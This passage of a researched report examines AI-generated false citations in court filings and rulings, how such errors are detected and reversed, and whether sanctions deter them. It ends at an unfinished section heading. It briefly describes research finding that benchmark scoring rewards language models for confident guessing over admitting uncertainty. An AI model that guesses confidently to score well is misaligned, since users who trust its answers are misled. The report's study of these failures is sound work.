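# Finding and reversing errors caused by AI after the fact: courts, journals, agencies and companies

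## What has to happen for an AI-caused error to be found and undone?

After-the-fact correction means finding and undoing an error once the document, decision or product that contains it has taken effect. Institutions have long used it alongside checks made beforehand, such as an editor's reading of an article, because some mistakes always get past those checks. Courts hear appeals, journals publish corrections, benefit agencies reopen claims and manufacturers recall goods.

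Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, lawyers, scientists, officials and consultants have begun writing with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text on request. Some of that text is false. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, and it becomes an AI-caused error when nobody removes it before the text is used. The term also covers wrong decisions, such as when an agency stops someone's benefit because an AI system misread a file. The best-documented cases come from the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI in legal research, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations. The documented cases include judges' own orders.

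### Why the false content looks right

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible title, and none had the right title or year.

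Kalai and colleagues explain these errors partly by pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Models learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but a private person's birthday follows none. If the date appears once in the training text, or never, the model has little basis for choosing it over the 364 wrong ones, though it has learned very well how sentences about birthdays are written. Kalai and colleagues consider a test that uses the model's own probabilities to sort statements, half of them true and half random errors. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would missort the statements. It follows that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains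 no mistakes.

Developers then refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the hallucinations that persist after this stage. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more, on average, than "I don't know", so developers who tune a model for high scores encourage it to guess.

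Other explanations are compatible with this one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and research that traces part of the problem to human raters, who prefer answers that agree with them. It also reports that larger models are reasonably good at estimating how likely they are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Even so, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

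Citations are especially easy to invent convincingly because they have a fixed form. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a 2025 conference paper that cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. They could find no trace of the article. When they asked 13 models for lists of computer science references, 14% to 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. Those rates are a laboratory baseline, because ordinary use differs from asking for references in bulk.

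### Why people let it through

People usually read AI output before acting on it, but automation bias can keep them from catching even the worst errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, tested whether people notice a chatbot's errors, using reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone got about 46% right, while good advice raised that to 71% and bad advice lowered it to about 31%. In the first experiment, those who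 opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. Their confidence still rose. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) adds that immediate feedback and rewards for accuracy made people far more likely to override a wrong answer. Immediate feedback is hard to get outside a laboratory, where a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing may learn of the error weeks later or never.

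Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how well a real tool performs.

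In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) warn that a lawyer who spot-checks the first paragraphs of an AI-generated draft and finds them sound may stop checking carefully just before the fabrications begin. They base this on a drastically simplified model of how a language model works, so it is better taken as a caution about spot checks than as a prediction of where errors will fall.

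### The steps of a correction

Someone first has to notice the error and report it to a person or organization with the power to act, such as a judge, an editor, an agency or a company. That person or organization has to confirm the error and reverse the decision. Finally, someone has to tell everyone who relied on the error and compensate them for what they lost.

A correction can fail at any of these points. The detection rate, the share of errors that someone finds, is often low for the reasons above. People who notice an error may keep quiet or speak up too late. In court, a party who does not raise an error in time can lose the right to challenge it, which lawyers call forfeiture. Confirming an error may depend on an audit record, which is stored evidence of what a system received, what it produced and what happened as a result. Someone can use that record to reconstruct the decision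 later. To reverse an error, a court can vacate an order, which cancels its effect, and a journal can issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper's findings. These steps do not reach people who have already used the order or the paper.

Modest losses at each step add up quickly. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 errors are in effect and each step succeeds for 70% of the errors that reach it.

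| Step | Errors that get through it |
|---|---|
| Someone notices | 700 |
| That person reports it to a body that can act | 490 |
| The body confirms it | 343 |
| The body reverses the decision | 240 |
| Those who relied on it learn of it and recover their losses | 168 |

About 17% of the errors end up fully corrected, although no single step performs badly. Of the rest, there are 72 cases in which the institution reversed its decision but did not repair the harm, and 760 errors that are still in force. Those 760 make up the uncorrected backlog, which is the set of errors in force at a given time, whether or not anyone has found them.

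Perfecting one step while the others stay at 70% raises the share of errors corrected to only 24%. Correcting even half of the errors would require every step to succeed about 87% of the time. The share corrected also cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step, so if people notice only one error in ten, even a perfect appeals system will correct at most one in ten.

Real rates are hard to find, but Xu and colleagues have some data on the early steps in science. Of 30 peer reviewers who answered their survey, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly. When asked what they do about a suspicious reference, 44.4% of respondents said they check it privately or ignore it, neither of which alerts anyone else. The sample is small, and people tend to overstate their own diligence, so more errors may go uncaught or unreported than these figures suggest. Confirming errors also takes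 a lot of work. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to examine 2,530 references that the team's software had flagged. Only 739 were invalid, which gives the software a precision (the share of its flags that were real errors) of 29%.

### Which errors are easier to find and undo

A fabricated citation refers to a court case, paper or other source that does not exist, while a misrepresented source exists but does not say what the writer cites it for. Anyone with access to a good index can expose most fabrications in a few minutes. To expose a misrepresentation, someone has to read the source, understand it and compare it with the claim, and people may disagree about the result. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, classified the citation errors in real court filings and tested five AI models as checkers, all of which struggled with the subtler categories.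 Specialised legal tools do not remove the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, without confirming them.

Counts of AI-caused errors are skewed towards fabrications for this reason. A low count of misrepresented sources may only mean that few people have read the cited sources to check.

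Whether an error is isolated or repeated also matters. Invented references are mostly isolated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found them spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few. They also vary from one run to the next. When Xu and colleagues repeated the same requests, genuine references recurred much more often than invented ones. Finding one fabrication therefore helps little in finding the next.

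In a repeated error, one cause produces the same mistake many times. Xu and colleagues found a machine-learning paper cited under the same wrong title in 16 other papers. The likely source was the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, which gave the wrong title to anyone who clicked it. Nothing suggests that AI was involved, but the same pattern can be expected when an agency runs thousands of cases through one faulty system. Many such systems are older programs that apply fixed rules and are not AI in the modern sense.

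If 10,000 people receive wrong decisions and 1% of them complain, the agency gets 100 complaints. If the errors are isolated, those complaints can lead to 100 corrections, leaving 9,900 people with wrong decisions. If one fault caused them all, a single complaint could be enough to find every case, provided that an official looks for the cause instead of just correcting the complainant's case and the agency's records show who else the fault affected. Otherwise, only the 100 people who complained can expect corrections.

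### Waiting for complaints or going to look

Institutions find errors either by waiting for someone to complain, which political scientists call a fire alarm, or by inspecting systematically, which they call a police patrol. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the terms to explain why the US Congress seemed to put so little effort into watching federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) defines both. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to detect and discourage violations. In a fire alarm system, it creates procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse an agency and seek a remedy.

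One institution's routine inspections, or "patrols", can alert another institution to a problem, as a "fire alarm" would. The manual's example of a fire alarm is the 2014 response to long waits for care at veterans' health facilities. Congress learned about the waits from news outlets and from the veterans department's inspector general, whose job is to inspect.

For AI-caused errors, the person who raises the alarm depends on the setting:

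- In court it is usually the opposing lawyer or the judge. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, both challenged a brief that cited six non-existent opinions, as Restrepo and colleagues recount.
- At a journal it is a reader who looks for a reference and cannot find it, or a researcher who audits reference lists.
- At a public agency it is the person who has lost a benefit or received a bill.
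- At a company it is typically a customer or client who has paid for the faulty product or report.

Alarms are attractive because other people do the monitoring. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe an alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that reaches the boss with little or no effort on the boss's part. They also explain that alarms can miss errors that benefit the people who would report them. Students complain about a grade that is too low but not one that is too high, and an agency's clients protest when it refuses a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, explains that officials may therefore give in to unjustified demands to avoid a complaint, and that agencies may respond by ignoring some legitimate complaints.

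Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that complaints about a decision come from the groups it affects, so they are not necessarily credible. This matters little when the overseer can check the complaint easily. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to attack a brief, but a judge can look up a supposedly invented case without trusting the lawyer. A complaint that a real case does not support the argument takes the judge longer to check, so the lawyer's motives matter more.

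Complaints are also a poor measure of how many errors there are. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that the affected people challenge, and the overturn rate is the share of those challenges that succeed. Neither rate shows how many errors affected people who never complained, including those who had no idea that anything was wrong. Estimating the total requires drawing a sample from all decisions and checking each one in it, and someone has to pay for that work. Even then, errors outside the sample remain uncorrected until someone looks for them.

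## How do courts catch fabricated citations, and do penalties reduce them?

*Mata v. Avianca*, the early case with the six non-existent opinions, was a personal injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. According to Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose the airline's request to dismiss the claim because their research subscription covered few federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found they had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept defending the cases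 after others had challenged them.

### Who notices a fake citation

The opposing lawyer is often the first to notice fabricated citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which opposing counsel told the court about 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. The lawyer who had submitted them then filed more.

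Sometimes the court finds fabricated citations that the opposing lawyers missed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeals court decision, 21 of the 23 case quotations in one side's opening brief were fabricated. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* notes that the opposing lawyers learned of the fabrications only after the court ordered an explanation. The court fined the lawyer who filed the brief $10,000 but refused to make him pay his opponents' costs, because they had not noticed the fabrications or reported them.

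That refusal gives lawyers a financial reason to check what the other side files. An Illinois case had the opposite result. A law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The lawyer who signs a filing still has the main duty to check it, according to a guide to Charlotin's database by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. But some judges now expect opponents to help. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court said that it expected all parties to report citation errors, and warned that unnoticed errors could lead to a result the law does not support. Barago (2026) similarly advises lawyers in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* that they can no longer assume the cases their opponents cite exist.

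This arrangement depends on at least one side checking the citations. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed fabricated ones. If lawyers on both sides rely on AI research without checking it, only the judge and the judge's clerks might still look the cases up.

Checking citations is also becoming harder. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark decisions, which other courts had typically cited more than 500 times. The decisions GPT-4o cited were less prominent, with typical counts as low as 105. A lawyer who knows the field might be suspicious of a landmark case they don't recognize, but wouldn't find it unusual not to recognize a minor one. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so there are more to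 check.

AI can also be suspected of errors that a person made. Above the Law's *It's Not an AI Hallucination, It's Lazy Editing of a Human Paralegal* (2026) describes *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a New Jersey case in which the judge and the defence both spotted citations and quotations attached to the wrong cases in a brief drafted by a paralegal. After months of investigation and a hearing, the judge concluded that nobody had used generative AI.

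Nobody appears to have counted how often opponents find fabricated citations and how often courts do. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) comes closest, reviewing 100 resolved US cases involving lawyers, but it examines what the lawyers did after someone had found the error. Fabricated citations seem most likely to go unnoticed when neither side has a lawyer or one side never responds, and some end up in the judge's ruling.

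### What a court can do

A judge who suspects a fabrication usually starts with an order to show cause, which requires the person who filed the document to explain the filing and say why no penalty should follow. Many cases end with little more than that order. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) searched the 719 incidents in Charlotin's database in mid-December 2025 and found warnings in about 28%, fines in about 19% and dismissal of the case in about 2%. Most of the 51 US fines were below $5,000.

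The heavier sanctions take several forms:

- A court can make the offender pay for the time that the other side spent on the fakes. In Alabama this came to more than $55,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, and the judge also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.
- It can remove a lawyer from the case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding fictitious material in three filings.
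- It can suspend a lawyer. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months from practice before it, as Vaquill recounts.
- It can end the case against the offending side. A New York federal judge did this and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

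The last of these is hard on clients, who may lose a sound claim because of their lawyer's research.

Fabrications can involve facts as well as law. In a murder appeal, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Someone has to compare the brief with the trial record to find that kind of error, because looking up case names won't reveal it.

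Even after a court punishes the lawyer, someone still has to correct the filing by withdrawing the false material and every argument that depended on it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported. According to Vaquill, the court held that this corrected nothing and called it a coverup. The penalties and fee awards in that case reached $110,204, the largest sum for any US lawyer in the database as of October 2026.

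Courts treat lawyers less harshly when they admit their errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, in February 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Texas fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient had she accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The judges in *Lnu* made a similar point. Feldman found that serious consequences were markedly less common when lawyers admitted the error promptly, and more common when they blamed others or gave misleading explanations. Candour may not explain the whole difference, because lawyers who confess quickly may also be more careful and have made smaller mistakes. Rewarding candour still helps with correcting errors, since the lawyer who filed a fake citation is well placed to say which other parts of the document came from the same source.

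### What the public count measures

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in law. He lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and also includes some in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. The database omits accusations on which no court has ruled, fakes that nobody caught, and usually fakes that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

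The list has more than tripled in less than a year.

| Date | Decisions listed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 | Social Science Space |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

About two-thirds of the entries are American. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, divides the US decisions by who used the AI:

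| Who used the AI | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| People without lawyers | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Expert witnesses | 4 | 2 |

In Britain, too, most recorded incidents involve people without lawyers. Of the 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% involved people without lawyers and 18% involved lawyers, while the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

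Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. The number he has found is small compared with the millions of documents that courts receive.

### Have penalties reduced the problem?

By Langham's figures, US courts issued 11 decisions of this kind in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025, and 668 in 2026 by late July. Liu and colleagues argue that this growth contradicts the prediction that well-publicised sanctions would make people more careful. They also quote judges who imposed heavier penalties because lighter ones had failed to deter.

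The growth in the number of decisions is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems. That number depends on how many people file AI-assisted documents, what share of those documents contain fakes, how often someone notices, and how often the judge then writes about it. If AI-assisted filings triple while the share containing fakes halves, the number of filings with fakes still rises by 50%, even though people have become much more careful.

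AI use has grown. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Three years of headlines have also given judges and opponents reason to be suspicious, and Charlotin has been collecting the cases they catch since 2025. All of this would raise the count even if the share of filings with fabricated citations had stayed the same.

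#### How much a lawyer risks

Penalties can hardly deter anyone if they are rare or small. Langham describes a crackdown, but by her own figures US courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9%). They referred 11% of the 2025 cases to disciplinary authorities and 3% of the 2026 cases. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a penalty in July, so the real decline may be smaller. In both years the most common monetary sanction was between $1,000 and $5,000, though the largest awards make the news. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Charlotin said in April 2026 that penalties were rising.

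By Vaquill's count in October 2026, 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers carried a penalty or fee award of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. So a lawyer whose fake citation ends up in a written decision has had about a one-in-four chance of having to pay, but it is unknown how often fake citations lead to such decisions. Public embarrassment may matter more than the money. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, suggested to Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers to pay attention.

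Larger fines would not deter lawyers who do not know they are taking a risk. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. About 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices, which often lack the staff and time for a second check. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, but this does not prove that punishment fails. One of them accounted for four cases within 30 days, probably too short a time for the first decision to have affected the later filings. *Flycatcher* is clearer evidence, since the lawyer filed more fake citations after an opponent had exposed the first ones.

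#### Lawyers and people without lawyers

A possible defence of penalties is that they deter lawyers, and that the total is rising because of people who represent themselves. These litigants have no licence to lose and seldom read legal news. Many do not know that AI invents cases, and they lack subscriptions to the commercial databases where they could check. Pfefferkorn points out that training courses and ethics opinions for lawyers will never reach them. Courts are also more reluctant to fine them. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, a 2023 Australian appeal, the court dismissed a self-represented man's case, which relied on fictitious authorities, but imposed no penalty.

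If that defence were correct, lawyers' share of US cases should be shrinking. Lawyers made up 42% of the lawyer and self-represented cases in the data that Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025. In Langham's figures, they account for 40% of all US cases in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026. A drop that small could easily be chance. The number of lawyers' cases also more than doubled, from about 17 a month in 2025 to about 37 a month in 2026. Penalties could still be having an effect if lawyers have taken up AI much faster than other people, but there is no good measure of how fast each group has taken it up.

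#### The fall in 2026

The strongest evidence of improvement is a recent fall in logged cases. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. As late as April, Charlotin was still saying that the rate was increasing.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 of the 2,334 cases for the years before 2026, but the database held only 719 in mid-December 2025. A few of the extra 220 or so will date from the last weeks of December, but most must be older decisions that reached him late. Late additions could also erase much of the drop between the first and third quarters, which is 86 cases, or 19%.

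The figures for US lawyers show no fall up to October. Langham counted 256 cases for 2026 on 27 July, and Vaquill counted 361 in data from 10 October. Their counts for 2025 differ by only one case, so the 2026 counts are comparable. Cases rose by about 42 a month between the two dates, compared with 37 a month up to July, though some of the added cases will be earlier decisions that Charlotin found late.

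Charlotin thinks the worldwide fall, if real, is mostly due to better AI models and tools. There is some reason to doubt this, because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented citations at a rate of 6.57%, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release. But their tests end in late 2025, so they do not cover the models people were using when the count began to fall.

Errors may also be taking a less noticeable form. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the judges in *Fletcher* observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that by October, 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. If AI tools invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of court decisions about AI errors will fall faster than the number of errors.

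Better tools should reduce fabricated citations by everyone, whereas tougher penalties should mainly affect lawyers, who have careers to protect. Lawyers' cases have not fallen faster than other people's, so the evidence so far favours better tools, or poorer detection, over deterrence. Checking this properly would require quarterly figures for each group and a comparison between strict and lenient courts. There is no official US count, and Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that Congress should require the federal courts' administrative office to publish one.

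Proposals in some states would add duties that apply before a document is filed. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a proposal by California's state bar to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would go further by covering anyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers. Signing would count as a statement that the citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated.

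## What happens when the error is already in a judge's ruling?

A fake case in a lawyer's brief does little harm if the judge spots it. Once the judge relies on it in a ruling, the losing side has to obey the ruling, and other lawyers may cite the ruling as law, until the judge withdraws it or a higher court vacates it.

### How a fabrication gets into a ruling

Federal judges employ law clerks, usually young lawyers, who research and draft much of the text in their rulings, and law students often help as interns. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings on the same day after lawyers found false material in them. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had done legal research with ChatGPT, against the judge's policy. A clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool,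 to pull together information from the case file. Both judges said that their staff normally review a draft several times, but that in each case an early draft went out by mistake.

In many state courts, the judge announces a decision, asks a lawyer for one side to write it up as a proposed order, and signs the result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, describes this practice as pretty common in some trial courts. It saves the judge time, but anything the lawyer's AI tool invented can end up in the signed order.

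Judges also use AI. In a property dispute in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a trial judge relied on four precedents that did not exist. ApniLaw reports that the judge told a higher court this was their first time using an AI tool to draft an order.

A false citation becomes more believable once it is in an official document. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, calls this "citation laundering". In *Citation Laundering* (2026), he says each person who passes the citation on assumes someone earlier checked it, so nobody does.

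### Who noticed, and what the courts undid

| Ruling | Who raised the error | When | What happened to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix, New Jersey, June 2025 | Losing side's lawyer | After 22 days | Judge withdrew it the next day |
| *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, Mississippi, July 2025 | Losing side's lawyers | After 2 days | Judge replaced it the next day, but one fake case remained |
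| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia | Losing side | On appeal | Appeals court vacated it and ordered a new hearing |
| *Payne v. State*, Georgia, September 2025 | Appeal judges | After 6 months | State supreme court vacated it and ordered a new one |
| *Campos and Munoz*, California, heard September 2024 | Losing side | On appeal, more than 10 months after the hearing | Appeals court left it in force |
| *Gummadi Usha Rani*, India, August 2025 | Losing side | On appeal | High Court upheld it, then the Supreme Court halted the case |

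The two rulings drafted by court staff were challenged within weeks. The false material first appeared in the rulings themselves, and the lawyers who read them knew the cases well. In *Shahid* and *Payne*, however, the winning side had already put fake cases in its briefs, and nobody had caught them before the judge signed the ruling. This is a plausible reason for the difference in timing, though six cases are too few to prove a pattern.

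#### CorMedix

Judge Neals's ruling of 30 June 2025 let shareholders go ahead with a lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. On 22 July the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent the judge a letter listing errors in the ruling, which ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes. Neals had cited three real decisions as helpful to shareholders when the companies had won all three. He had also quoted other decisions for words they did not contain, and attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. Lichtman said the company was not asking the judge to reconsider, but Neals withdrew the ruling on 23 July, noting that it had been entered in error.

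The correction was quick, even though the errors involved real decisions rather than invented ones. But lawyers for shareholders in another case had already cited the ruling to their own judge. They agreed to withdraw the citation after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors. A docket entry in New Jersey does not notify judges elsewhere who have been asked to follow the ruling.

#### The Mississippi orders

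On 20 July 2025 Judge Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

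The state's lawyers objected two days later. Wingate took the order off the public docket and put up a corrected version, also dated 20 July. The new version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals decision. Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month, but nobody removed it. The judge had corrected the errors the state complained about without checking all the other citations.

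The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket, marked as superseded, so that the appeals court would have a complete record. He refused and called the mistakes "clerical". Wingate (2025) later defended the removal in a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, writing that he did not want anyone, particularly people without lawyers, to cite a faulty draft in future cases, and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. But the appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached the original to a later motion, Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. Wingate's worry was reasonable, but the state's request would have addressed it, because a reader who sees that an order is superseded knows not to cite it.

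The parties had got the order changed but still did not know what had caused the errors. Wingate had declined to explain, and Neals's office had declined to comment. Ben Cooper, a law professor, told Mississippi Today that it might be virtually impossible to learn whether Wingate's staff had used AI. In October 2025, after questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, both judges admitted that their staff had used it. The committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* summarises the new precautions they described. Neals banned clerks and interns from drafting with AI. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case.

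Attaching printouts would have exposed the *Cousins* citation, because there was no such case to print. In his letter, written three months after the newspaper's report, Wingate mentions neither that citation nor any check of earlier orders from his chambers. If the clerk had used Perplexity on other drafts, these precautions would not reveal any errors in them.

Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case continues. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated it on 22 October 2026, fifteen months after the first order, so the state can now enforce the law while the case proceeds. The court also moved the case to another judge, a step it calls extraordinary, but imposed no sanction.

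It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. At the hearing, one of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. But the main opinion also faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent. The third judge agreed only with the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. The injunction might have been vacated even without the fabrications, and it might have been upheld despite them if its legal reasoning had been sound.

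#### Three orders in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of it. The trial judge refused. The order, which her husband's lawyer had apparently written, cited two fake cases. When she pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer ignored it and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were bogus. The appeals court vacated the order, gave the wife a new hearing and fined the lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* reprints much of the 2025 decision.

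In *Payne v. State*, Hannah Payne, who was convicted of murder and is serving life in prison plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to draft both the state's arguments against the request and the order that denied it. At a hearing in March 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court justices revealed that some of the cited cases did not exist, according to Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026). The prosecutor replied that someone had revised the order after she prepared it. Her draft was 37 pages long and the signed order was 33, according to Law & Crime. Whoever revised it left in at least nine citations to cases that either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

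The justices vacated the order that May. Justice Land (2026), in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, wrote that the trial court must issue a new order and that neither side's lawyers may prepare it. Two justices dissented in part, only over the criticism of the district attorney's office. The decision leaves Payne's conviction in place, and the trial judge may well refuse a new trial again, citing real cases this time. Her appeal has been delayed because the justices put off deciding its merits while they dealt with the citations.

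Five weeks later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, another Georgia appeals court found at least one hallucinated case in an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. The order also misquoted real cases and ignored binding precedent. In *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, Berman quotes the court's remark that it had to remind lawyers and judges of their duties "yet again". The trial judge had almost certainly signed the order before the *Payne* decision came out, so the case does not show that *Payne* failed as a warning.

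### The dog case

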